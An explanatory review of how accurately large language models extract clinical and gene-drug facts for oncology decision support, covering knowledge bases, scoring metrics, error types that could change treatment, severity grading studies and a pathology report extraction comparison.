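# Accuracy of large language models for clinical text mining and the risks of errors in oncology decision support

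## What is a language model asked to extract, and how do its answers reach a treatment decision?

Clinical text mining uses software to turn what clinicians and researchers write into data that a computer can sort, count and search. In oncology, much of the information that decides a patient's treatment exists only as prose, in pathologists' descriptions of tumours, oncologists' letters, laboratory comments on gene tests, and a large research literature on which drugs work against which mutations. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models for this work. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary English. Turning free text into a structured fact is called *extraction*. For example, a user pastes in a pathology report, asks for the tumour stage, and gets back "pT3".

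Hospitals load the extracted facts into cancer databases, research groups use them to find trial candidates, and they are also the input to decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for treatment decisions. A wrong fact can therefore lead to the software suggesting a drug that does not suit the tumour, several steps after the extraction, when the people reading the suggestion no longer have the original sentence in front of them.

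### One patient's record

An invented patient, aged 58, had a cancer removed from her colon two years ago, and the disease has since spread to her liver. The pathologist's report on the removed bowel is partly organised under headings and partly written as free description. Her oncologist's notes from each clinic visit contain abbreviations, paragraphs copied from earlier notes and remarks about side effects. A laboratory sequenced the tumour's genes, and its report lists one *variant* (a specific change in a gene) of interest, KRAS G12C, which replaces the amino acid glycine with cysteine at position 12 of the KRAS protein.

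From these documents a person or a model fills in a form. Each item on the form is a *field*.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour type and site | Adenocarcinoma, sigmoid colon | Pathology report |
| Depth and lymph nodes | pT3, pN1b | Pathology report |
| Surgical margins | Clear | Pathology report |
| Metastases | Liver | Clinic notes |
| KRAS | G12C | Gene test report |
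| Earlier chemotherapy | Fluoropyrimidine, oxaliplatin, irinotecan | Clinic notes |

Some of these are much easier to extract than others. "KRAS G12C" appears verbatim in the laboratory's report. The pathologist may have written only that the tumour grew through the muscle of the bowel wall into the surrounding fat, so the reader has to know that this counts as T3. The chemotherapy row takes the most work. The oncologist wrote "FOLFOX" and, eleven months later, "switched to FOLFIRI". Whoever fills in the form must know that both regimens contain a fluoropyrimidine, that FOLFOX adds oxaliplatin and FOLFIRI adds irinotecan, and that the patient actually received the drugs. A model can leave out a fact that is in the text (an *omission*) or supply one that the text does not support (an *invention*, often called a hallucination).

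### What the research literature adds

Her record doesn't show which drug works against a colon cancer with KRAS G12C. The oncologist needs published trials, case reports and laboratory experiments for that. The facts to extract from these sources are *gene-drug links*, which state whether a gene or variant makes a given type of cancer sensitive or resistant to a drug. *Enhancing Document Retrieval for Curating N-ary Relations in Knowledge Bases* (Wang, 2025) gives the basic parts of one such link as a database stores it: the gene DDR2, the variant G253C, the drug dasatinib, and the number of the supporting article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. A model that extracts links has to find the names and also pair them correctly, and an article that tests four drugs on three variants allows many wrong pairings.

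A model that works from abstracts alone lacks much of the evidence. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, report that 61% of the clinically relevant claims in one large cancer database depend on experimental results or tables missing from the article's abstract. Full text is often off limits too. By Wang's count, licences permit automatic text mining of only 7.5 million of the 37 million articles in PubMed.

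### Knowledge bases and evidence levels

Oncologists cannot search this literature again for every patient, so specialist curators read much of it in advance and record the results in a *knowledge base*, a database of variants and their effects on treatment. Two of these knowledge bases appear repeatedly in research on language models in oncology.

CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer), led by a team at Washington University in St. Louis, is free and open to outside contributors. Volunteers submit entries, and expert editors accept, revise or reject them. More than 300 people had contributed by 2022, according to *CIViCdb 2022*. The basic unit is the evidence item, which ties one finding from one publication to one variant and one disease. *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer* (Danos, Krysiak and colleagues, 2019) requires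 twelve fields for every item, plus a drug for items about treatment. One of the twelve, which is easy to misread, records whether the study supports or does not support the stated effect, so an item can record that a trial failed to show sensitivity. That is a weaker finding than resistance, so a model that merges the two changes the item's meaning.

Each item also has an *evidence level*, a grade for how well the link is supported. In CIViC, Level A means a proven association or clinical consensus, typically from phase III trials or regulatory approval. Level B covers clinical trials and other patient data, usually with more than five patients. Level C covers individual case reports or small series, Level D covers experiments in animals or cell lines, and Level E covers indirect inference. The level depends on the kind of evidence, not the benefit to the patient, so a Level A item can establish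 that a drug fails.

A letter on its own can mislead, because the CIViC database uses letters from two scales. Its assertions, which summarize several evidence items, use the A to D scale from American professional societies' 2017 guidelines for reporting cancer variants.

OncoKB, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York, relies on its own trained staff to curate evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined their process, and its *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB* describes a table of 52 data points per clinical study, from the trial's phase to response rates and side effects. A colleague who did not do the curation then checks the work, and a committee of MSK physicians has to agree on the level of evidence. *Comprehensive Molecular Profiling of Colorectal Cancer With Situs Inversus Totalis* reproduces the definitions of these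 levels. Level 1 is for a biomarker that the FDA recognises as predicting response to an approved drug in that cancer, and Level 2 is for one that professional guidelines recommend as standard care. Level 3A needs compelling clinical evidence in the same cancer, Level 3B uses evidence from a different cancer, and Level 4 rests on biological evidence. Levels R1 and R2 mark resistance.

The FDA partially recognised OncoKB on October 7, 2021, according to MSK's *A Milestone for Precision Oncology*. The recognition covers a list of variants by tumour type with their FDA levels. It excludes the procedures OncoKB uses to link variants to particular therapies, which is the part a treating doctor most wants.

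Manual curation is slow. *OncoCITE*, a 2026 preprint that analysed the 11,312 items then in CIViC, found long delays before updates and too few entries on resistance. Reisle and colleagues say the bottleneck is the final review, which a small team of editors must do. Language models are used to draft entries from articles and to check whether an article supports a submitted entry.

### From the lookup to the tumour board

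The query for the invented patient consists of a gene (KRAS), a variant (G12C) and a cancer type (colorectal cancer). Based on OncoKB's *Data Release v4.25* (2025), it would return sotorasib, which blocks the mutant KRAS protein, at Level 1 in combination with panitumumab, an antibody against the growth-factor receptor EGFR. A similar pair, adagrasib with cetuximab, is also at Level 1. Panitumumab alone and cetuximab alone are at R1, the resistance level. Because the same drug name appears at both levels, software that stored "panitumumab" without its partner could recommend a treatment the cancer is likely to resist.

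According to ACCC's *FDA Approves Sotorasib With Panitumumab for KRAS G12C-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (2025), the approval also requires that the cancer is metastatic, that an FDA-approved test has found the mutation, and that the patient has already had fluoropyrimidine-, oxaliplatin- and irinotecan-based chemotherapy. Software can check the chemotherapy requirement only against the chemotherapy row of her form, which somebody worked out from two abbreviations in the clinic notes. If the extraction missed "FOLFIRI", she would look ineligible for a treatment she qualifies for.

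The evidence level also depends on the date of the lookup. In July 2024, OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* moved the drug repotrectinib from Level 3A to Level 1 for tumours with NTRK gene fusions, after an FDA approval. OncoKB's curators added 25 treatments during 2025, 15 of them at Level 1, according to *Data Release v6.1* (2026). A language model that answers from memory relies only on its training data, so it may return an outdated level without indicating that the level has changed.

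Developers therefore connect models to the databases. *CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) describes one such connection, using the example of what the variant EZH2 Y646F means in follicular lymphoma. The model identifies the variant and the disease. A server matches both to CIViC's preferred names, runs a query and returns the evidence items with links to their sources, and the model writes its answer from those. In early tests the model wrote its own database queries, but it got them wrong so often that the team now uses queries written in advance. CIViC holds evidence that the variant makes tumours sensitive to tazemetostat, a drug that has since left the market, so an accurate lookup can still return a treatment that nobody can prescribe. *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* (Jun, Tanaka and colleagues,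 2026) takes a similar approach to treatment advice.

Commercial products now combine the lookup with the patient's record. In September 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reported that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool used by 1.12 million verified US clinicians, will show OncoKB's entries next to patient information in Epic, a widely used patient record system.

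For difficult cases, the suggestion goes to a *molecular tumour board*, a group of specialists who choose treatment from a tumour's genetic findings. *The Knowledge Connector decision support system for multiomics-based precision oncology* (Hübschmann, Kreutzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a German programme for advanced cancers. A laboratory sequences the tumour, bioinformaticians process the raw data, and curators decide which changes matter and look for matching drugs. Then oncologists, geneticists, pathologists, molecular biologists and others discuss the case. The main bottleneck is the curators' largely manual search through knowledge bases.

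Published evidence often doesn't closely match the patient's case. One man in the programme had a cancer of the parotid gland with a fusion of the genes AGK and BRAF. The evidence came from laboratory models of melanoma and from individual patients with other cancers, one of whom had responded to sorafenib and another to cobimetinib, which inhibits the protein MEK. The board recommended sorafenib, a MEK inhibitor or both. A Level 1 match such as KRAS G12C requires far less judgement.

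*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (2026) separates three tasks for models: summarising the case, listing the options and predicting what the board will recommend. In a live trial at a head and neck cancer board, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), the members first decided as usual, then saw suggestions from two locally run models and could revise their decision.

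### From hand-typed forms to prompting

People first did the extraction themselves, reading charts and typing values into forms. Programmers then wrote rules, such as one that looked for "pT" followed by a digit, but these failed when a pathologist phrased things differently. Later, researchers trained statistical models on reports that experts had labelled. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026) describes one tool that predates generative models, the AI Pathway Companion, which gathered scattered data on prostate cancer patients and shortened the preparation of their cases. A trained model usually needed new labels for each new field. With prompting, a user can now describe the field in a sentence and get an answer within a minute. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology*, a 2025 scoping review of 24 studies by Chen, Alnassar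 and colleagues, shows this change. All six studies from 2019 to 2021 trained their models further on custom data, and none engineered prompts. Of the eighteen from 2022 to 2024, about half did such training and five engineered their prompts.

Four terms describe how a team sets up a model for a task. In *zero-shot* use, the model gets an instruction and the text but no solved examples. In *few-shot* use, the prompt also contains a few solved examples. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. *Retrieval* looks up documents or database entries and gives them to the model with the question.

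Reisle and colleagues used four methods on a single task, judging whether passages from an article support a CIViC entry. They ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 zero-shot, gave open models up to six examples, and fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.1. To check entries against whole articles, they split each article into 1,000-character passages and used a retrieval model to rank them by relevance to the entry. The names of these methods can differ in meaning between studies. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "zero-shot" for any model without special prompting, including models that researchers had fine-tuned on labelled reports.

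### How researchers score the answers

Prompting removes the need for labels in training, but researchers still need them for testing. To measure errors, they compare a model's output with a *reference standard*, a set of answers usually prepared by people. If an article contains 10 gene-drug links and the model returns 9, of which 8 are right, it has missed 2 links and returned 1 wrong one.

*Precision* is the share of returned facts that are correct: 8/9, or 0.89. *Recall*, also called *sensitivity*, is the share of the facts present that the model found: 8/10, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

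F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If a model returned only one link, and it was one of ten correct links, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

*Specificity* is the share of absent facts that the model correctly leaves out, so calculating it requires a count of the absent facts. Suppose the article mentions six variants and five drugs, which makes 30 possible pairs, and 20 of these are not links. If the model wrongly reports only one of those 20 as a link, its specificity is 19/20, or 0.95. If the article also mentioned six more drugs in passing, there would be 66 possible pairs, of which 56 are not links. Specificity would rise to 0.98 even though the model returned the same nine answers.

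*Field accuracy*, the share of fields across all reports that match the reference standard, has the same weakness. When most fields are blank for most patients, a model scores well by answering "not stated". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded the common label "No Evidence" from their scoring for this reason.

None of these measures reflects how a mistake would affect the patient. The one wrong link among the nine could have a misspelt drug name or the label "sensitive" where the trial found resistance, and F1 would be 0.84 either way.

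## Which extraction mistakes can change a cancer treatment?

Because F1 does not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, some researchers also sort errors by kind, but they have not agreed on a scheme. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found overlapping categories under different names. *MedError* (2025) collected 1,187 errors from four clinical extraction systems (480 missed facts and 707 false ones) and sorted them into 25 classes. Such classes help an engineer find the fault, but an oncologist needs to know which wrong fact ends up on the form and what a doctor would do because of it.

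### Missed facts, invented facts and guesses

Lung tumours with the gene variant EGFR L858R usually respond to tablets that block the EGFR protein. If a model misses this variant on the fourth page of a patient's gene report, she will probably start on chemotherapy or immunotherapy instead. The empty field doesn't prompt anyone to check, because it looks the same whether the test was negative, never done or overlooked. If the model misses a gene-drug link in a research article, the knowledge base lacks that link for every patient with the variant.

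Leaving out part of a patient's history can matter as much as missing a test result. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked summaries written by GPT-4 and found one that left out a known pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lung. In a woman with breast cancer, that history would count against using tamoxifen, a hormone drug that raises the risk of clots.

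Abbreviations and misspellings cause other omissions. *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that list which cancer drugs a patient received and when. One searched the notes for drug names from a dictionary, then had Qwen3, an open language model, check the matches. It missed "bev", short for bevacizumab, and "interfuron", a misspelling of interferon. An oncologist who relied on that timeline could offer either drug as if the patient had never had it.

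The same system also recorded a chemotherapy regimen the patient had never received. A clinician had mistyped the lung function measure "FEV1/FVC ratio" as "FEV1/FEC ratio", and the software interpreted "FEC" as fluorouracil, epirubicin and cyclophosphamide. Epirubicin damages the heart in proportion to the total dose, so oncologists limit how much a patient receives over a lifetime. A doctor might count the false record toward that limit and withhold a related drug that could have helped.

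An invented test result can lead to unnecessary treatment. If a model writes "HER2: positive" for a breast cancer whose report gives no HER2 result, the patient looks like a candidate for trastuzumab, an antibody against the HER2 receptor. Treatment would mean months of infusions and a risk to her heart, with little prospect of benefit if the tumour is HER2-negative.

Many of the values that models invent are for details missing from the report. *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering*, published in January 2025, tested an older model on extracting tumour size from 135 Japanese radiology reports on lung cancer. The model got 36 wrong. In 23 of those, the report gave no size, and 22 of the wrong outputs contained a false size. A guess of 4.5 cm could affect treatment, because oncologists usually consider drug treatment in addition to surgery once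 a lung tumour reaches about 4 cm.

Models can make the same mistake with numbers from scans. In the 2026 paper *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, a Llama model used nonexistent SUVmax values in 75 cases. SUVmax measures how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer on a PET scan, and a high value in a lymph node suggests that the cancer has spread there. GPT-5 made no apparent arithmetic errors in these tests, but all the models made some errors with medical concepts.

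Studies often count values the model made up together with other errors. For example, *Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (2026) uses one category for made-up and misread values. A reviewer can find a misread value by checking the sentence it came from, but a made-up value has no source sentence, so the reviewer has to search the whole note to be sure it is false.

### Why rare markers produce many false flags

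The numbers of missed and invented results depend on how common the marker is. Suppose 5% of 10,000 patients carry a marker that qualifies them for a drug, and a model reads their records with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99.

Of the 500 carriers, the model finds 475 and misses 25. Of the 9,500 patients without the marker, it wrongly flags 1%, which is 95 people. It has therefore flagged 570 patients, and 95 of those flags, or one in six, are false. The same model gives very different results for commoner and rarer markers:

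| Patients with the marker | Carriers missed | Patients wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 1% |
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 17% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 51% |

Overall accuracy hides this, as it does when most fields are blank. If 5% of patients have the finding, the model classifies 98.8% of all patients correctly, but a program that always answered "absent" would classify 95% correctly.

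A hospital can manage false flags for a rare marker if somebody rereads the original report before prescribing, which is feasible with 570 flags. Finding the 25 missed carriers would mean rereading the other 9,430 records. For a marker that rules a drug out, the consequences are reversed, so a false flag denies the patient a useful drug and a missed carrier receives one that is unlikely to work.

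### Reversed directions and lost conditions

Chronic myeloid leukaemia depends on an overactive form of the protein ABL1, which the drug imatinib blocks. The ABL1 variant T315I changes the place where imatinib binds, and the leukaemia stops responding. If a model extracts "sensitive" instead of "resistant", decision support software would suggest that a patient with T315I stay on imatinib while the disease progresses. Both words occur in the research literature next to the same drug and gene names, and a "not" or "despite" may be the only word that shows which meaning is intended. GPT-4 made comparable mistakes with patients' notes. In one summary that Williams and colleagues examined, it reported a negative result as positive for HINTS, an eye-movement examination that helps doctors recognise a stroke in dizzy patients.

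When an extraction drops a condition, the mistake is harder to notice because every word the model extracts may still be in the source. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) found two such cases while assembling resistance entries for an audit of whether models recommend drugs to which a tumour's mutation confers resistance. The entries came from five knowledge bases, whose curators often put the condition in a free-text description and leave it out of the structured fields.

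Doctors prescribe ponatinib because it still binds to ABL1 when the T315I mutation is present. Yet a naive reading of the entries yields the record "ABL1 T315I, ponatinib, resistant", which probably omits a second mutation. Some leukaemias carry T315I in combination (a compound mutation) with another change in the same ABL1 molecule, and several of these combinations do resist ponatinib. Software that stored only the short record would steer patients with T315I alone away from one of the few drugs that work for them.

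Olaparib blocks PARP, a protein that helps cells repair their DNA. A cancer cell with a broken BRCA1 gene already lacks another way of repairing DNA, so losing PARP as well tends to kill it. A BRCA1 mutation is therefore a reason to give olaparib. During treatment, however, some tumours acquire a second BRCA1 mutation that restores the gene's function, and the drug stops working. The entry in the Molecular Oncology Almanac, one of the five knowledge bases, describes this later event: "secondary mutations in BRCA1 may confer resistance to PARP inhibition".

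An extraction form with fields only for gene, drug and direction of effect cannot record that a resistance mutation is secondary. The model enters BRCA1, olaparib and "resistant", which makes olaparib appear unsuitable for a patient with ovarian cancer and an inherited BRCA1 mutation, even though the drug was developed for tumours like hers. A checker who confirmed only that the source mentions BRCA1, PARP inhibition and resistance would miss the error.

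Ashrafi and Daneshjou removed resistance entries that named a gene but no specific alteration, and those described with a qualifier such as "secondary", "acquired", "compound" or "reversion". The two rules cut the Almanac's resistance cases from 88 to 20 and the Cancer Genome Interpreter's from 226 to 113. CIViC lost none, because its curators attach evidence to specific molecular profiles. The researchers applied the rules by searching for patterns in the text, and no clinician has yet checked the results, so some misleading entries may remain and some sound ones may have been removed.

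Models also miss the conditions under which findings in research articles hold. In *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively*, published in April 2025, GPT-4 and Claude Opus extracted the link between warfarin and artery calcification but missed that it depended on age. The source text reported massive calcification in 20-day-old rats and less in 42-day-old rats. An oncology trial that found a benefit only in patients who had already had chemotherapy would pose the same difficulty.

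A patient's record may qualify a finding in brackets. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, a 2025 paper, quotes a cancer report that calls the resection margin negative but adds that the tumour was less than 1 mm from the edge. Many definitions would class that margin as positive because the risk of recurrence is high. Extracting only "margin: negative" would match the pathologist's wording, but the patient could then miss further surgery or radiotherapy that the distance would justify.

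### The wrong variant, cancer type or evidence level

Neighbouring variants in the same gene can need different drugs. In lung cancer, tumours with deletions in exon 19 of EGFR (an exon is a segment of a gene) respond well to the standard EGFR tablets, whereas those with most exon 20 insertions respond poorly. A model that records "exon 19" instead of "exon 20" can therefore lead the oncologist to choose the wrong drug.

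The cancer type matters as much. Many melanomas with the BRAF V600E variant respond to drugs that block BRAF. Colon cancers with the same variant rarely shrink on a BRAF inhibitor alone because they reactivate the growth signal through EGFR, so doctors add an antibody against that receptor. If the extraction drops "melanoma" from a trial result, the software may suggest a BRAF inhibitor without the antibody for a patient with colon cancer.

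Sometimes the wrong character is already in the text when the model reads it. Hospitals often scan old reports and use software to convert the images to text. In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, the conversion software turned "MA" into "M1", the code for distant metastases, and the language model copied the error. A patient with a curable tumour could then appear on a list for palliative care, which aims to control the disease and relieve symptoms.

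A model can extract the gene, drug and direction correctly but overstate the strength of the evidence. For example, if a drug killed pancreatic cancer cells with a certain variant in a laboratory dish, that is Level D evidence. If the model records it as Level A, a tumour board may choose the drug over established chemotherapy or a clinical trial the patient could have joined. Ashrafi and Daneshjou cite a 2025 benchmark by Lin, Kao and colleagues in which three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) systematically placed cancer variants in stronger evidence tiers than the evidence supported.

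### Planned, given or stopped

The patient with KRAS G12C from the previous section qualifies for sotorasib with panitumumab only after chemotherapy that includes irinotecan. If her oncologist planned FOLFIRI and then cancelled it, a model that records the plan as a treatment makes her look eligible before she is. If she did receive FOLFIRI but the model records it as only a plan, she looks ineligible, just as she would if the model had missed it altogether.

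GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind in the emergency department summaries when it listed a painkiller as given, although the doctor had ordered it and the patient never received it. In two other summaries it reported an interim plan as the final one. Zhang and colleagues found that their models were unsure whether to include scheduled chemotherapy. The people who prepared the reference timelines had also labelled scheduled treatments inconsistently, so a score on those items is weak evidence of which answer a doctor would want.

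A model can miss a treatment that was given if it misreads a table. One note had a table of drugs given on a certain date, in which "TRASTUZUMAB" was followed by "None Entered". The column headings showed that this meant no start or end date had been entered for the whole course. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, took it to mean that a time was missing and excluded the dose.

Doctors also don't always record that a drug was stopped. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, a 2026 study of diabetes and cholesterol drugs, many notes mentioned only that a drug "had no effect" or "caused diarrhea", and prescription data confirmed that the patient had stopped collecting it. A model that relies on the word "stopped" could list a chemotherapy tablet as current months after severe diarrhea had ended its use. An oncologist might then take the cancer's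 growth as proof that the drug had failed.

Dates directly affect treatment in ovarian cancer. Oncologists have traditionally called a tumour platinum-resistant if it returns within six months of the last platinum chemotherapy, and they then usually choose other drugs. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the language model copied the dates and separate software converted them to a standard form. For a note written on 10 February 2013, that software turned "January 9" into 9 January 2012. If the last platinum dose were dated a year too early, a resistant tumour would look sensitive, and the patient could receive more of a drug that had just failed.

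Models can also misread or overlook a patient's earlier procedures and treatments. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the two models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, in some cases mistook tissue sampling during an endoscopy for an R1 resection, an operation that leaves microscopic tumour behind and usually calls for further treatment. They also mistook a diagnostic tonsillectomy for an attempt to cure. In other cases they overlooked earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents, which matters because a second full dose to the same area can destroy healthy tissue.

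### How studies grade severity

Most studies count errors without analysing the harm they might do to patients. Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of medical summaries and found only one that had analysed this harm, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts to grade errors by hand. The researchers had GPT-4 (June 2023 version) write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary care visits. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the prompt or the workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major"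 if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of inventions) | 19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual invention was much more likely to be major than an individual omission, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major invention. The two percentages in the abstract, 1.47% and 3.45%, have different denominators, so they can't be added together or read as the share of notes with a mistake.

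Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues.

The pooled rates also depend on which experiments the researchers chose to run. When they told GPT-4 to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it produced 54 inventions, more than a quarter of the total, compared with nine under an earlier prompt. In another series, GPT-4 filled in a fixed structure for a patient record system, a task much closer to extraction. With the same model, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none over 25 transcripts. Clinicians who wrote notes for comparison made slightly more inventions and fewer omissions than the model.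 All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first experiments used prompts from the company's own product.

For major errors, the team added a risk score borrowed from medical device assessment. The score combines the worst likely consequence, from minor upset to several deaths, with a likelihood. The likelihood reflects how often such errors appeared in the notes, not the chance that a given error would injure someone.

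Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the notes of 100 randomly chosen adult visits to an emergency department in San Francisco, and two doctors in training reviewed each summary. Of the summaries, 42% contained invented information, 47% had omissions, 10% had inaccuracies, and only 33% had no errors. One senior emergency physician then scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the mean score was 0.57.

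Three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine, and the physician gave this a 6. The other two errors scored 4. One summary omitted that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another omitted an eye pressure measurement.

The mean score can be close to zero even when a few errors are dangerous. For example, ten harmless mistakes scored 0 and one mistake scored 6 average 0.55. The scores are also only ranks, so averaging them treats seven inconveniences as equal to one death.

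In this study, inventions had the lowest average score (0.42, against 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies), whereas Asgari and colleagues found inventions to be the more serious kind of error. Much of the difference comes from the source material. The hospital had removed identifying details from its notes, and GPT-4 filled those gaps 15 times. Many other inventions were sensible advice about follow-up or when to return that the original doctor had not written down. Excluding these two types raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

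Two other studies assessed consequences more directly. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), physicians saw pairs of summaries, one better than the other, imagined that a clinic had used the worse one, and rated how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. Members of the head and neck tumour board judged, yes or no, whether a model's advice was potentially hazardous. They said yes in 27% of ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. The number of members who rated each of the 17 patients varied, so some patients count more than others in these percentages.

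### What the grades leave out

All these grades estimate potential harm. To observe actual harm, researchers would have to follow patients whose doctors used the output, and few have done so. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that nine took place in real clinical use and nine described any monitoring after deployment.

Doctors also disagree about what matters, especially when information is missing. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians independently marked the important facts that summaries of doctor-patient conversations had left out. Among 826 items, one marked 27 and the other 31, and they agreed on 21. A severity score from a single physician, such as the one in the emergency department study, has the same uncertainty but doesn't show it.

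Using a language model as the grader is cheaper, but it can make omissions harder to count. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one set of instructions told the model to examine each item in a note that was worded differently from the transcript, and to flag it if the difference would change a clinician's understanding of the patient. This check can miss omissions because a fact left out of the note has no wording to compare with the transcript.

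Neither of the two large grading exercises concerned cancer treatment, and their scales do not carry over easily. An emergency physician can judge an error by what will happen to the patient in the next few days. The harm from a missed EGFR variant is months on a less effective drug, and nobody can tell from one patient's course whether the other drug would have worked better. An error's grade may also change over time. Missing KRAS G12C in the colon cancer patient's record does little harm while her first chemotherapy is working, but once FOLFIRI fails, the same omission can keep her from getting the next treatment.

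## How accurate are models at reading a single pathology report?

A pathology report on a removed tumour is usually about a page long. A model can read it all at once and has no older notes to reconcile, so it should be one of the easier documents in a cancer record. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, measured how often four models extract the data correctly. They used 1,113 reports on mouth cancers from patients who had surgery at a cancer hospital in India between 2012 and 2020. Each model filled in the same 25 fields, including tumour size, T category, margin status and spread to the lymph nodes of the neck. The reference standard was a clinical database that staff filled in during routine care. A clinician and a pathologist had checked it against the reports, but it still contains some errors.

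The models ran in October 2026. Two of them are generative, meaning that they write their answers as text: GLM-5.3-flash, which runs in the cloud, and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, which Mallick and Roy ran on their own machine. The other two, Tev1 4B and Nimble 9B, are *decision models*, a type that appeared in September 2026. A decision model receives the report and, for each question, a fixed list of permitted answers. It returns one answer from the list and a probability for every option, and it writes no text. (The labels 4B and 9B give a model's size in billions of parameters.)

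### From field accuracy to whole forms

| Model | Field accuracy | Field accuracy to the power 25 | Reports with all 25 fields right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.986 | 70% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.918 | 12% | 5.7% |
| Tev1 4B | 0.917 | 11% | 10.0% |
| Nimble 9B | 0.862 | 2% | 1.8% |

A form is fully correct only if every field is correct. If a model has a 0.986 chance of getting each field right and its mistakes are independent, it gets ten fields right with probability 0.986¹⁰, or 0.87, and all 25 with probability 0.986²⁵, or 0.70. With 50 fields at the same accuracy, about half of the forms would be fully correct.

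The third column is only an estimate because it assumes that mistakes are independent, and real mistakes aren't. GLM did slightly better than the estimate, which happens when mistakes are concentrated in a few reports. Qwen did worse. It was right about the worst pattern of invasion, which describes how the tumour's edge breaks up as it grows into healthy tissue, in only 39.9% of reports, so it could get all 25 fields right in at most 39.9% of reports.

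A researcher who wants the tumour sizes of 1,113 patients needs only one column of the database and can tolerate one or two errors per hundred. But a tumour board reads the whole row for one patient, and more than a quarter of GLM's rows contain at least one mistake.

### The 33 reports with tumour at the margin

When a pathologist finds tumour at the cut edge of the specimen (an involved margin), doctors usually offer a second operation, or radiotherapy combined with chemotherapy. Of the 1,113 patients, 33 had an involved margin. The table gives each model's sensitivity for that finding and for three others that influence treatment after surgery.

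| Finding | Reports with it | Tev1 | Nimble | Qwen | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour around nerves | 464 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tumour growing out of a lymph node | 239 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Depth of invasion over 10 mm | 327 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Involved margin | 33 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Tev1 found 16 of the 33 involved margins and GLM found 31. These misses barely affect average field accuracy. The test has 27,825 answers (1,113 reports times 25 fields), so a model that missed all 33 involved margins would lose about 0.1 percentage points. The sensitivities are also uncertain because there are only 33 involved margins. GLM's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.98.

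Nimble made the opposite mistake with margins. It called 424 of them close (less than 5 mm from the tumour) or involved when the database had 207, so more than half of its warnings were false. Qwen found 35% of the 207 in the database. Qwen and Tev1 show no difference in field accuracy, so a hospital choosing between them on that measure would miss that Tev1 is better at close margins and worse at involved ones.

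### When a model's probability is a good warning

Decision models return a probability with every answer, which could help a reviewer choose which answers to check. This works only if the probabilities are well *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9, about 90 of them are correct.

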